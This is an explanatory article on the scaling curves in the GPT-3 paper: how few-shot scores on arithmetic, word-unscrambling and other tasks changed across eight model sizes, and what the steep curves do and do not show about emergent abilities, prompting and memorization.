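# Smooth and abrupt scaling curves in the GPT-3 evaluations, and the dispute over what they show

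## How a score on one task is plotted against model size

A scaling curve shows how well language models of different sizes do on one task. Each point is a separate model, with its score on the vertical axis and its size, or the amount of computation used to train it, on the horizontal axis. In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI published several dozen such curves for GPT-3, a language model it had trained in eight sizes. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that scores on most tasks climbed fairly smoothly as the models grew. Arithmetic scores rose more abruptly. On three-digit addition, for instance, the smaller models got almost nothing right and the largest got 80%. Researchers have argued ever since about what the steep curves mean.

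### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is often a whole word but sometimes part of a word or several digits. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 words. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The eight GPT-3 models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

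Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts these tokens, and lower is better. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the reported figure is usually the average over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero.

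In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along a smooth power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters (leaving out the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and N_c is a constant fitted to the data. The formula holds when the model has ample text to learn from. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also found power laws for the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Brown and colleagues extended the computation curve by two orders of magnitude with the GPT-3 models and saw only small deviations from the power law.

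This power law was fitted to data, and it has limits. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law with an explicit floor and treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured a similar exponent, 0.083, over the first six sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models from the research group EleutherAI, but the seventh size did not fit the line. There is also no settled explanation of why cross-entropy follows a power law, which *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still considers a fundamental question.

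### Prompts, scoring rules and chance

The loss covers text of every kind, so a score on one task requires a separate test. Brown and colleagues gave the model each task through the prompt, the text that the model continues. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only an instruction. One-shot testing adds one worked example, and few-shot testing adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so the examples affect its answers only as part of the prompt.

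Brown and colleagues scored arithmetic by exact match, so the model had to write the whole answer correctly. An answer with one wrong digit scored zero, the same as nonsense. For multiple-choice tasks, the model did not have to write anything. The researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the listed options, usually adjusting for length, and counted the item as correct if the right option scored highest.

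The two scoring rules give the curve different floors. A model that guesses among options scores at chance, which is 20% for the five-option analogy questions from the old SAT college entrance exam and about 33% for ANLI, a test with three possible answers about how two sentences relate. A score of 33% on ANLI is therefore at the floor, even though it appears a third of the way up an axis that starts at zero. With exact match the floor is close to zero, because a guess is unlikely to match a four-digit number. The ceiling is normally 100% under either rule. Any curve that goes from floor to ceiling has to rise from one and level off at the other, so an S shape is unremarkable in itself. The dispute is over how few model sizes the rise takes.

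A flat stretch at the bottom of a curve can also hide progress. Each of the GPT-3 arithmetic tests had 2,000 problems, so the lowest score above zero was 0.05%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, call this limit the resolution of the test. A model able to solve one problem in 10,000 would score exactly zero about four times in five. On multiple-choice tests, noise around the chance level can obscure small early gains. Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation on their 1,500 ANLI questions at 1.2 percentage points.

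### Why a smooth average does not settle the curve for one task

The score on addition need not improve as smoothly as the average loss. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer of an addition problem, and that the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0 between one model size and the next. That drop lowers the average loss over all text by 0.00005. By the power law, doubling the parameters lowers an average loss of 2 by about 0.1, which is 2,000 times as much. The model could therefore go from failing at addition to doing it perfectly, and the improvement would not be visible in the loss curve.

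Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described any one task as a "tiny slice" of what a model can output. They compared it to daily weather, which varies far more than a seasonal average.

Michaud and colleagues showed that a smooth average could consist entirely of jumps. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, each of which a network has either learned or not, and that bigger networks learn more pieces, starting with the most often useful. If the k-th piece helps with a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), and learning it cuts the loss on that text by a fixed amount, then the loss still to be removed after n pieces is proportional to the sum of all the later shares, which shrinks roughly as n^−α. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, so this remaining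 loss follows a power law in N.

One test used an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles, some far more common than others. The average loss followed a power law. Each puzzle had a rough size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded.

The results on real text were less clear. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but more typically it improved at several. They warned that the abrupt drops might be noise, since they had no repeated training runs at each size to compare, and that a smooth underlying process could be the simpler explanation of language models. Their work shows that smooth averages and sudden jumps can coexist, but not that performance on real tasks jumps.

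Related evidence comes from training a single model, where the horizontal axis is time instead of size. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that many S-shaped curves with different timings add up to a smooth one. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose loss changed at the same moments. Grouping by plain loss picked out the positions of the digits, but carrying a one showed up only after they also split each example's loss by the direction in which the parameters were moving. This supports the idea that a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes, though the same breakthroughs wouldn't necessarily appear between one model size and the next.

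The scoring rule can also make the two curves differ. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) measured the loss on six tasks with steep score curves. The loss was already improving at model sizes where the scores were near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues later based their argument on a formula that converts per-token accuracy into an exact-match score.

### The size axis, and one curve drawn several ways

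Scaling curves nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. This makes the smaller models easier to tell apart. On a linear axis ending at 175 billion, the seven smaller GPT-3 models would all fall in the first 8% of the width. A logarithmic axis also suits the power law, under which each doubling brings the same proportional gain. If the vertical axis is logarithmic too, a power law becomes a straight line. Task scores, however, usually go on a linear vertical axis.

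Some researchers, including Wei and colleagues, plot training computation instead of parameters. Wei and colleagues found similar shapes either way, because most model families scale the two together. The GPT-3 models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the choice hardly matters for them. It can matter when comparing families. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about as much computation to train.

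The choice of axis can greatly change how a curve looks. For example, five hypothetical models could take the same test of 10,000 addition problems, with each model's score equal to a quarter of its size in billions of parameters.

| Parameters (billions) | Score | Position on an ordinary axis | Position on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.4% of the width | 0% of the width |
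| 4 | 1% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 16 | 4% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 64 | 16% | 25% | 75% |
| 256 | 64% | 100% | 100% |

With linear axes, these points form a straight line with no visible jump. If only the model-size axis is logarithmic, the curve stays near the bottom for half the width of the graph, and the last step accounts for three quarters of the height. If both axes are logarithmic, the line is straight again, and all three plots are accurate.

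The spacing between model sizes also affects how abrupt a curve looks. Suppose the laboratory had not trained the 64-billion-parameter model. The logarithmic plot would then rise from 4% to 64% in one step, and a reader couldn't tell whether the missing model would have scored 5% or 60%. If the laboratory instead kept that model and added models of 32 and 128 billion parameters, scoring 8% and 32%, the largest single step would shrink from 48 points to 32. Spacing matters for GPT-3 because its largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, while each earlier step multiplies the size by between 1.7 and 2.8.

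### Steepness, predictability and change in kind

Wei and colleagues started from the broad idea that a change in quantity can produce a change in quality. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and they inferred that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues separated two claims in this, that the abilities appear sharply and that they appear unpredictably. Of these three claims about a curve, one can hold without the others.

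Steepness is how much of the rise in the drawn curve happens within one or two steps between neighbouring models. It depends on the axes and on which models exist. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 language-model tests, measures it by dividing the range of the scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared change). Five models with evenly rising scores get a value of 4. The invented curve gets 7.3, or 21 if the 64-billion-parameter model is removed. The formula does not include the horizontal distances between the models.

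A curve is predictable if a forecaster could have worked it out from the smaller models alone. The invented curve is steep on the usual axes but easy to predict, since the scores of 0.25%, 1% and 4% show that the score quadruples whenever the size does. On a test of only 100 problems, those first scores might well be 0, 1 and 4, or 0, 0 and 6, which would make the pattern much harder to see. The forecast also has to fail eventually, because the same rule would give the next model in the series a score of 256%. A gradual curve can also surprise people by levelling off. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) ask what "cannot be predicted" is supposed to mean, and the answer depends on what the forecaster has measured and which rule they extend.

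A change in kind is a change in how the model reaches its answers. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network succeeds at a task and has also formed new internal representations that allow a shorter description of how it works. They compare this to fluids, which physicists describe by pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. Their definition doesn't require an abrupt change. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) collects other definitions, including any property that a model has without explicit training for it, which doesn't depend on the shape of a curve either.

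A score alone can't show a change in how models do a task. Two models might both get 80% of additions right, one by recalling sums from its training text and the other by adding digits and carrying. To tell them apart, someone would have to study their mistakes, search the training text for the sums, or look inside the networks.

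## What the GPT-3 paper measured in May 2020

Brown and colleagues ran the same tests on all eight model sizes and printed every score in one long appendix table. Later arguments about the steep curves mostly concern a few rows of it. The full table is less tidy than the usual summary, in which arithmetic scores jumped and all others rose smoothly.

### The models and the tests

The eight models have 125M, 350M, 760M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B and 175B parameters (M for million, B for billion). About 60% of their shared training mixture was filtered web pages, and the rest was a more selective collection of web pages, two sets of books and English Wikipedia.

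The models differed in more than size. The smallest has 12 layers and the largest has 96, and the researchers trained the bigger models on larger batches of text with smaller adjustments at each step. They chose the exact layouts partly to suit their hardware, since Kaplan and colleagues had found evidence that the loss is not very sensitive to such choices. The researchers reported only one model of each size. A second training run at 13B might have given a noticeably different addition score, but the table has no repeat runs to compare.

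Most of the tests came from existing datasets. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, each with several accepted forms of the right answer. In HellaSwag the model picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage, which a reader can guess only by following the whole passage. In the few-shot setting the prompt contained 64 worked examples for TriviaQA, 20 for HellaSwag and 15 for LAMBADA. Brown and colleagues usually drew these examples at random for each question. Where a dataset had separate development and test questions, they tried several numbers of examples on the development questions and used the best number on the test questions.

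They wrote the arithmetic tests themselves, to see whether the models could carry out simple reasoning that was unlikely to have appeared word for word in the training text. There were ten:

- addition and subtraction with two, three, four and five digits, which makes eight tests
- multiplication of two-digit numbers
- a calculation with three one-digit numbers and two operations, such as 6+(4*8)

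The few-shot prompt contained 50 solved problems followed by a new one, phrased as a question such as "What is 98 plus 45?" The researchers drew both numbers at random from 0 to 99 for the two-digit tests, from 0 to 999 for the three-digit tests, and so on. A "three-digit" problem can therefore contain a number with fewer digits, and a subtraction can have a negative answer.

The researchers also wrote five word tasks. Each distorted the same 10,000 common English words of 5 to 14 letters in a different way, and the model had to write the original word after seeing 100 solved examples. The random insertion task puts a punctuation mark or space between each pair of letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". The cycled letters task moves letters from one end of the word to the other ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"). One anagram task scrambles everything except the first and last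 letters, and an easier one leaves the first two and last two in place. The fifth task spells the word backwards. Each word counts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 0.05 for each arithmetic problem, so smaller differences can be measured on the word tasks.

### Few-shot scores at all eight sizes

The scores below are percentages of correct answers in the few-shot setting. The first table covers six of the existing datasets.

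| Model | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | ANLI, round 3 | WiC | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 6.96 | 33.5 | 22.0 | 35.0 | 49.8 | 42.9 |
| 350M | 16.3 | 43.1 | 40.4 | 34.4 | 55.0 | 58.9 |
| 760M | 26.5 | 51.3 | 63.2 | 35.1 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| 1.3B | 32.1 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 53.0 | 69.6 |
| 2.7B | 42.3 | 62.9 | 78.1 | 32.7 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| 6.7B | 51.6 | 67.3 | 79.1 | 33.9 | 53.1 | 60.7 |
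| 13B | 57.5 | 71.3 | 81.3 | 34.5 | 51.1 | 66.1 |
| 175B | 71.2 | 79.3 | 86.4 | 40.2 | 55.3 | 82.1 |

Addition (+) and subtraction (−), by number of digits:

| Model | 2-digit + | 3-digit + | 4-digit + | 5-digit + | 2-digit − | 3-digit − | 4-digit − | 5-digit − |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 350M | 4.10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
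| 760M | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.3B | 4.50 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.70 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2.7B | 8.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 7.35 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 6.7B | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 13.6 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 13B | 55.5 | 8.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 52.4 | 9.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 175B | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.30 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 26.8 | 9.90 |

The other two arithmetic tests and the five word tasks:

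| Model | 2-digit multiplication | Three one-digit numbers | Random insertion | Cycled letters | Easier anagrams | Harder anagrams | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 1.35 | 1.70 | 0.11 | 4.63 | 1.94 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 350M | 2.90 | 2.15 | 0.28 | 9.27 | 4.80 | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| 760M | 2.70 | 3.90 | 2.19 | 10.7 | 7.59 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| 1.3B | 2.85 | 5.75 | 4.18 | 14.5 | 9.87 | 3.05 | 0.17 |
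| 2.7B | 4.25 | 6.20 | 6.61 | 16.7 | 12.6 | 3.81 | 0.24 |
| 6.7B | 6.10 | 7.60 | 11.0 | 21.9 | 18.9 | 5.49 | 0.30 |
| 13B | 7.05 | 9.95 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 8.38 | 0.42 |
| 175B | 29.2 | 21.3 | 67.2 | 37.9 | 39.7 | 15.1 | 0.44 |

The body text of Brown and colleagues' paper gives 80.2% for three-digit addition and 66.9% for random insertion, slightly different from the appendix table. The smallest model's one-shot and few-shot scores also match to the last printed digit on about twenty tasks, including two-digit addition, LAMBADA and all three rounds of ANLI. That is too many matches for chance, so one column probably repeats the other. The smallest model's points on the few-shot curves therefore deserve little weight, but the dispute does not depend on them.

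TriviaQA is the clearest example of smooth scaling. The score rose with each increase in model size, and the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic size axis, flattening slightly at the end. HellaSwag scores also rose at every step, by 3 to 8 points per doubling of size up to 13B and by about 2 points per doubling from there to 175B.

The few-shot score on LAMBADA rose overall with model size, but it fell by 6 points between 760M and 1.3B parameters and then rose by 21 points at 2.7B. The zero-shot score rose evenly from 42.7% to 76.2%. The prompt probably explains the difference. In the few-shot setting, the passage ends with a blank, and the model has to work out from the examples that exactly one word belongs there. The two smallest models scored lower with these examples than without them, and all eight scored lower with one example than with none. Brown and colleagues thought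 the drop with one example might occur because the models need several examples to recognize the pattern.

### Tasks that hardly moved

On ANLI, where random guessing scores about 33%, the seven smaller models scored between 30.9% and 36.0% in all three rounds. The 175B model scored 36.8% in the first round, 34.0% in the second and 40.2% in the third. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the third-round score is well above chance. Brown and colleagues wrote that the model "shows signs of life" there, and that it had closed nearly half the gap between chance and the best earlier result, 48.3% by a model with extra training on the task. ANLI is one of the few tests where, as in long-number addition, only the largest model scored well above chance, but the rise is only 6 points.

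WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50%. No model did better than 55.3%. The researchers ran the official test questions only on the largest model, which scored 49.4%. They tried several phrasings without success. In the zero-shot setting all eight models scored exactly 0%, far below chance, so the zeros must come from the way the prompt or the scoring worked and don't measure what the models could do.

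In CB, the model is given a short passage and must classify a statement as true, false or neither. Accuracy fell at three of the seven steps to a larger model. Every CB score is a multiple of 1/56, which suggests that the development set had only 56 questions. One question would then be worth 1.8 points, and the standard deviation of a score near 60% would be about 6.5 points, so the rises and falls up to 13B could easily be noise.

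### The word tasks

Brown and colleagues described the word tasks differently from arithmetic. They wrote that performance on the word tasks "tends to grow smoothly with model size", and singled out random insertion as the one with an upward slope. Accounts of the sharp rises that include word unscrambling among the tasks that suddenly started working omit this distinction.

Accuracy on words with cycled letters rose from 4.63% for the smallest model to 37.9% for the largest, with a gain at every size. Accuracy on both kinds of anagram also rose at every size, reaching 39.7% on the easier kind and 15.1% on the harder. The 6.7B model already solved about 2,200 of the 10,000 cycled words, so it would be strange to call the largest model's 3,800 a new ability. Accuracy on random insertion rose more abruptly. The smallest model recovered only 11 of the 10,000 words, and the three largest models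 scored 11.0%, 27.3% and 67.2%.

No model reversed more than 0.48% of the words correctly in any setting, and some of those 48 or so correct answers may not have required any reversing. When Brown and colleagues checked this task for overlaps with the training text, they found trivial items such as "kayak", which is the same word backwards. Few-shot scores tended to rise with model size, but only from 0 to 0.44%. The models read tokens instead of letters, which makes all five tasks harder than they look to a person.

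### Two-digit sums rose first

The caption of the arithmetic graph by Brown and colleagues describes "a significant jump from the second largest model" to the largest. This is right for most of the ten tests, but two-digit addition improved almost as much in the step before, rising from 11.9% at 6.7B parameters to 55.5% at 13B and then to 100% at 175B. Two-digit subtraction followed much the same pattern.

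Each extra digit moved the rise in addition scores to larger models. Accuracy on three-digit addition was 0.90% at 6.7B (18 of 2,000 problems), 8.40% at 13B and 80.4% at 175B. In four-digit addition the same three models solved 3, 8 and 510 problems. In five-digit addition the 13B model solved one problem and the 175B model solved 186. Two-digit scores had already begun to rise at 13B. Because the arithmetic curves did not all turn upward between the same two sizes, there is less reason to suspect something peculiar about the largest model, such as a difference in how the researchers trained it.

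Accuracy on two-digit multiplication stayed between 1.35% and 7.05% for models up to 13B parameters, then reached 29.2% at 175B. A model that always answered 0 would score about 2%, because about 2% of the problems have a zero as one of the two numbers, and the small models scored little higher. Something similar probably happened with zero-shot two-digit subtraction, where the four smallest models each got exactly 25 of the 2,000 problems right. About 1% of those problems have the answer 0, so four models that each wrote one fixed answer could easily get that score.

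The test with three one-digit numbers is the least abrupt of the ten. Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 1.70% to 21.3%, and the last step accounts for a little over half of the rise. It was also the hardest of the short-number tests for the largest model, which got about four out of five problems wrong despite adding two-digit numbers perfectly.

### The gap between 13B and 175B

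Brown and colleagues trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 13.5-fold gap. On the usual logarithmic axis, that gap takes up 36% of the range from 125 million to 175 billion.

One way to correct for unequal steps is to divide the gain by the number of doublings of model size:

gain per doubling = (score of larger model − score of smaller model) / log₂(size of larger model / size of smaller model)

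The step from 6.7B to 13B parameters is 0.956 doublings, and the step from 13B to 175B is 3.75. The table below applies the formula to both steps, with results in percentage points.

| Task | Gain, 6.7B to 13B | Per doubling | Gain, 13B to 175B | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5.9 | 6.2 | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Cycled letters | 5.8 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 2.7 |
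| Easier anagrams | 6.7 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| Random insertion | 16.3 | 17.0 | 39.9 | 10.6 |
| 2-digit addition | 43.6 | 45.6 | 44.5 | 11.9 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 38.8 | 40.6 | 46.5 | 12.4 |
| 3-digit addition | 7.5 | 7.8 | 72.0 | 19.2 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 8.15 | 8.5 | 85.0 | 22.7 |
| 4-digit addition | 0.25 | 0.3 | 25.1 | 6.7 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 0.95 | 1.0 | 22.15 | 5.9 |

The rise in two-digit addition still looks sharp, and it is sharpest between 6.7B and 13B parameters, a step the caption doesn't mention. The score gained 45.6 points per doubling in that step, compared with 2.3 between 2.7B and 6.7B. Two-digit subtraction has the same pattern. No other gain per doubling in the few-shot scores above is close to these two.

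Three-digit addition also improves abruptly when gains are measured per doubling of model size. Accuracy rose 0.1 percentage points per doubling between 2.7B and 6.7B parameters, 7.8 between 6.7B and 13B, and 19.2 between 13B and 175B. The last figure is an average over nearly four doublings, so the curve must have been at least that steep somewhere between 13B and 175B, and it may have been much steeper.

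Accuracy on the random insertion task starts rising faster between 6.7B and 13B parameters. It then rises more slowly relative to model size between 13B and 175B, although the jump from 27.3% to 67.2% in that step stands out on the graph.

Four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication look much less abrupt when their gains are measured per doubling of model size. Between 13B and 175B parameters, they gained 6.7 and 5.9 points per doubling, similar to TriviaQA, which gained between 6 and 10 points per doubling at every step up to 13B. They are still unusual because their gains began so late, after six or seven model sizes with almost no progress.

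"Smooth" is also an imprecise description of the LAMBADA results. Accuracy on LAMBADA rose about 20 points per doubling in model size between 350M and 760M parameters, and again between 1.3B and 2.7B, slightly more than the average for three-digit addition across the gap. However, the second-smallest model had already reached 40% on LAMBADA, and an uneven climb from there attracts less notice than a rise from under 1%.

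The calculation cannot show how scores changed between 13B and 175B. If the three-digit addition score rose steadily on the logarithmic axis, a 48B model would have scored about 44%. If it rose as fast as the two-digit score did between 6.7B and 13B, the 72-point rise would have taken about 1.6 doublings in model size. The score could then have reached 80% by about 39B, or stayed near 8% until about 58B. All three curves pass through the published points. Even more curves are possible for two-digit addition, because its score reached 100% at or before 175B and could not rise further.

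The speed of improvement can also be measured in proportional terms instead of points. The score on three-digit addition rose by a factor of 9.3 between 6.7B and 13B parameters, from 0.90% to 8.40%, and by a factor of 9.6 between 13B and 175B. The first increase took less than one doubling of model size, and the second took almost four. The curve therefore appears steepest before 13B on a logarithmic vertical axis, but between 13B and 175B on a linear one.

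### How the number of examples changed the curves

The scores so far, except where noted, come from the few-shot setting. Brown and colleagues also tested the same models with one example and with none, and the curves changed shape. The table gives scores for three tasks at the five largest model sizes. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation's on a scale from 0 to 100.

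| Task and examples in the prompt | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition, none | 0.85 | 1.10 | 2.54 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
| 2-digit addition, one | 4.00 | 12.1 | 19.6 | 73.0 | 99.6 |
| 2-digit addition, 50 | 4.50 | 8.90 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Random insertion, none | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 8.26 |
| Random insertion, one | 1.18 | 1.67 | 3.46 | 6.62 | 45.4 |
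| Random insertion, 100 | 4.18 | 6.61 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| French to English, none | 3.13 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 21.2 |
| French to English, one | 26.3 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 33.7 |
| French to English, 64 | 31.1 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 |

The 13B model scored 15.4% on two-digit addition with no examples in the prompt, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with 50. Someone who had only the one-shot scores would conclude that models learn two-digit addition at 13B, with little left to learn at larger sizes, while someone who had only the zero-shot scores would place most of the rise between 13B and 175B. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so a steep curve partly reflects how well the model works out the task from the prompt. Brown and colleagues similarly concluded that adapting to the task, or at least recognizing it, matters for getting the sums right.

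Oddly, the 2.7B and 6.7B models did worse on addition with 50 examples than with one. So did the 13B model on three-digit addition, scoring 15.4% with one example and 8.40% with 50, though it did better with 50 on subtraction. The researchers noted that, in general, more examples are usually but not always better, and did not explain the addition results. They described one-shot and zero-shot arithmetic as somewhat worse than few-shot, which is true of the 175B model. It scored 65.5% on three-digit addition with one example and 80.4% with 50.

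"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that the 175B model with no examples significantly outperformed every smaller model with 50. This holds for nine of the ten arithmetic tests. On the test with three one-digit numbers, the 175B model scored 9.75% with no examples and the 13B model scored 9.95% with 50. On two-digit addition, the 175B model scored 76.9% with no examples and the 13B model scored 55.5% with 50, but the 13B model nearly matched the larger one when given one example, scoring 73.0%.

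The model size at which random insertion scores rise sharply also depends on the number of examples in the prompt. With 100 examples, the rise comes between 6.7B and 13B parameters. With one example, it comes between 13B and 175B, where the score goes from 6.62% to 45.4%. With no examples, even the largest model scored only 8.26%. Brown and colleagues took the poor zero-shot scores as a sign that the models learn the word tasks from the prompt at test time. They thought such artificial tasks were unlikely to appear in the training text, but could not confirm this.

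With no examples (zero-shot), French-to-English translation scores jumped from 3.13 for the 1.3B model to 20.6 for the 2.7B model, then fell to 15.1 at 6.7B. Five of the six translation directions showed the same steep rise at 2.7B and drop at the next size. Brown and colleagues nonetheless described "a smooth trend of improvement with model capacity" for all language pairs and all three settings. Their few-shot graph fits that description, but the zero-shot scores do not. The jump disappears with a single example, which raises the 1.3B model's score to 26.3. That model could evidently translate some French, and perhaps failed with no examples because it did not treat the question as a request for a translation. The zero-shot prompt was also worded differently from the others, so the number of examples is not the only difference.

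This is a reason for caution about any single curve that stays flat at low scores. The low zero-shot translation scores up to 1.3B parameters come largely from the prompt. The low arithmetic scores seem to depend less on the prompt, because models below 2.7B scored under 6% on two-digit addition in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. But the published scores cover only one number of few-shot examples and one wording of the arithmetic questions.

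### Whether the models had memorized the sums

A large enough model might get arithmetic right by memorizing answers from its training text, and a larger one could memorize more of them. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", and found 17. They found 2 of their 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems. Since the 175B model got about 1,600 of the additions and 1,900 of the subtractions right, they concluded that it could have memorized only a trivial fraction of its correct answers.

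The search would miss a sum set out in a column, or a table of prices with a total underneath. It also covered only three-digit problems. A text collection is unlikely to contain most of the million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 in any form, but web pages and schoolbooks could well contain sums for a large share of the 10,000 pairs from 0 to 99. Brown and colleagues report no search for two-digit problems, so their check does little to rule out memorization as an explanation for the steepest rise in the table.

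"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" cites GPT-3's wrong answers to arithmetic problems, which often contained mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, as a second sign that the model was trying to do the calculation instead of looking up a table. The paper doesn't count these errors or break them down by model size. A model would also be expected to miss carries if it had memorized the sums of single digits and wrote them down column by column, which would be only a small part of knowing how to add.

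That possibility can be checked against the scores. A model that added each column correctly but never carried would be right only when no column needed to carry into the next. With random digits, a column needs no carry 55% of the time, so such a model would score 55% on two-digit addition, 30% on three-digit, 17% on four-digit and 9% on five-digit. The 175B model scored 100%, 80.4%, 25.5% and 9.30%. It must have carried correctly most of the time on two and three digits, and at least sometimes on four. Its five-digit score is almost exactly what a model that never carried would get, so that score alone does not show whether it carried.

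The comparison is more puzzling for the 13B model. Its few-shot score of 55.5% on two-digit addition is close to the no-carry figure, but it scored 73.0% with one example, so it must have carried in some problems. On three-digit addition it scored 8.40%, far below the 30% that a reliable column-by-column adder would score without ever carrying, so its errors must have included more than missed carries.

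Besides the arithmetic check, Brown and colleagues searched more broadly for test questions in the training text. They had meant to remove all such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they removed every test question that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter, and scored the models again on the rest. Most scores barely changed. LAMBADA had substantial real overlap, yet the score on its clean questions was within half a point of the full score. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the score fell by 3 points, and it fell by a similar amount for a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorize. The researchers suspected that the removed questions were simply easier, but could not prove it, and marked the PIQA scores with an asterisk.

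## Attempts to extrapolate the curves, 2020 to 2023

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post on the LessWrong forum, Lukas Finnveden (2020) extended the GPT-3 curves to models not yet built. He wanted to know how much more computation a model of the same kind would need to approach the best possible scores, as evidence about when language models might do economically useful work. In 2022 and 2023, he checked his forecasts against newer, larger models.

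### Finnveden's method

Finnveden started from the few-shot scores and kept the 11 groups into which Brown and colleagues had sorted their tests. Translation is one group, for example, the ten arithmetic tests are another, and the five word tasks make up a third, which he called "scramble". He then put all the scores on a common scale:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

A score of 40.2% on the third round of ANLI, where chance is about 33%, is roughly 10% of the way from chance to a maximum of 100%. The maximum was often a guess. Where he had a human score, he assumed that the best possible result was about 5% higher. For translation he chose 55 BLEU, which he called somewhat arbitrary. With that maximum, GPT-3's 39.2 on French to English becomes 71%, but a maximum of 45 would have made it 87%.

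Next he averaged the scores within each group and then across groups, so that each group counted equally. When he averaged over individual tests instead, the overall curve bent upward more sharply at the largest model, because arithmetic had ten tests and a typical group had only four or five.

Finnveden used the logarithm of the loss, instead of model size, for the horizontal axis. All eight GPT-3 models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so the small ones were unusually good for their size. The formulas he took from Kaplan and colleagues implied that a model of about 4 billion parameters could match the 1.3B model's loss with only 20 billion tokens. A trend drawn against size would therefore understate how much a bigger model gains when its training text grows along with it. Plotting against loss avoids this, but only if two models with the same loss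 do equally well on the tests, regardless of their size and amount of training text. Finnveden identified this as the crucial assumption and was happy to make it.

He then fitted two kinds of curve to each group. The first was a straight line. The second was an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100% and is steepest at 50%:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·x))

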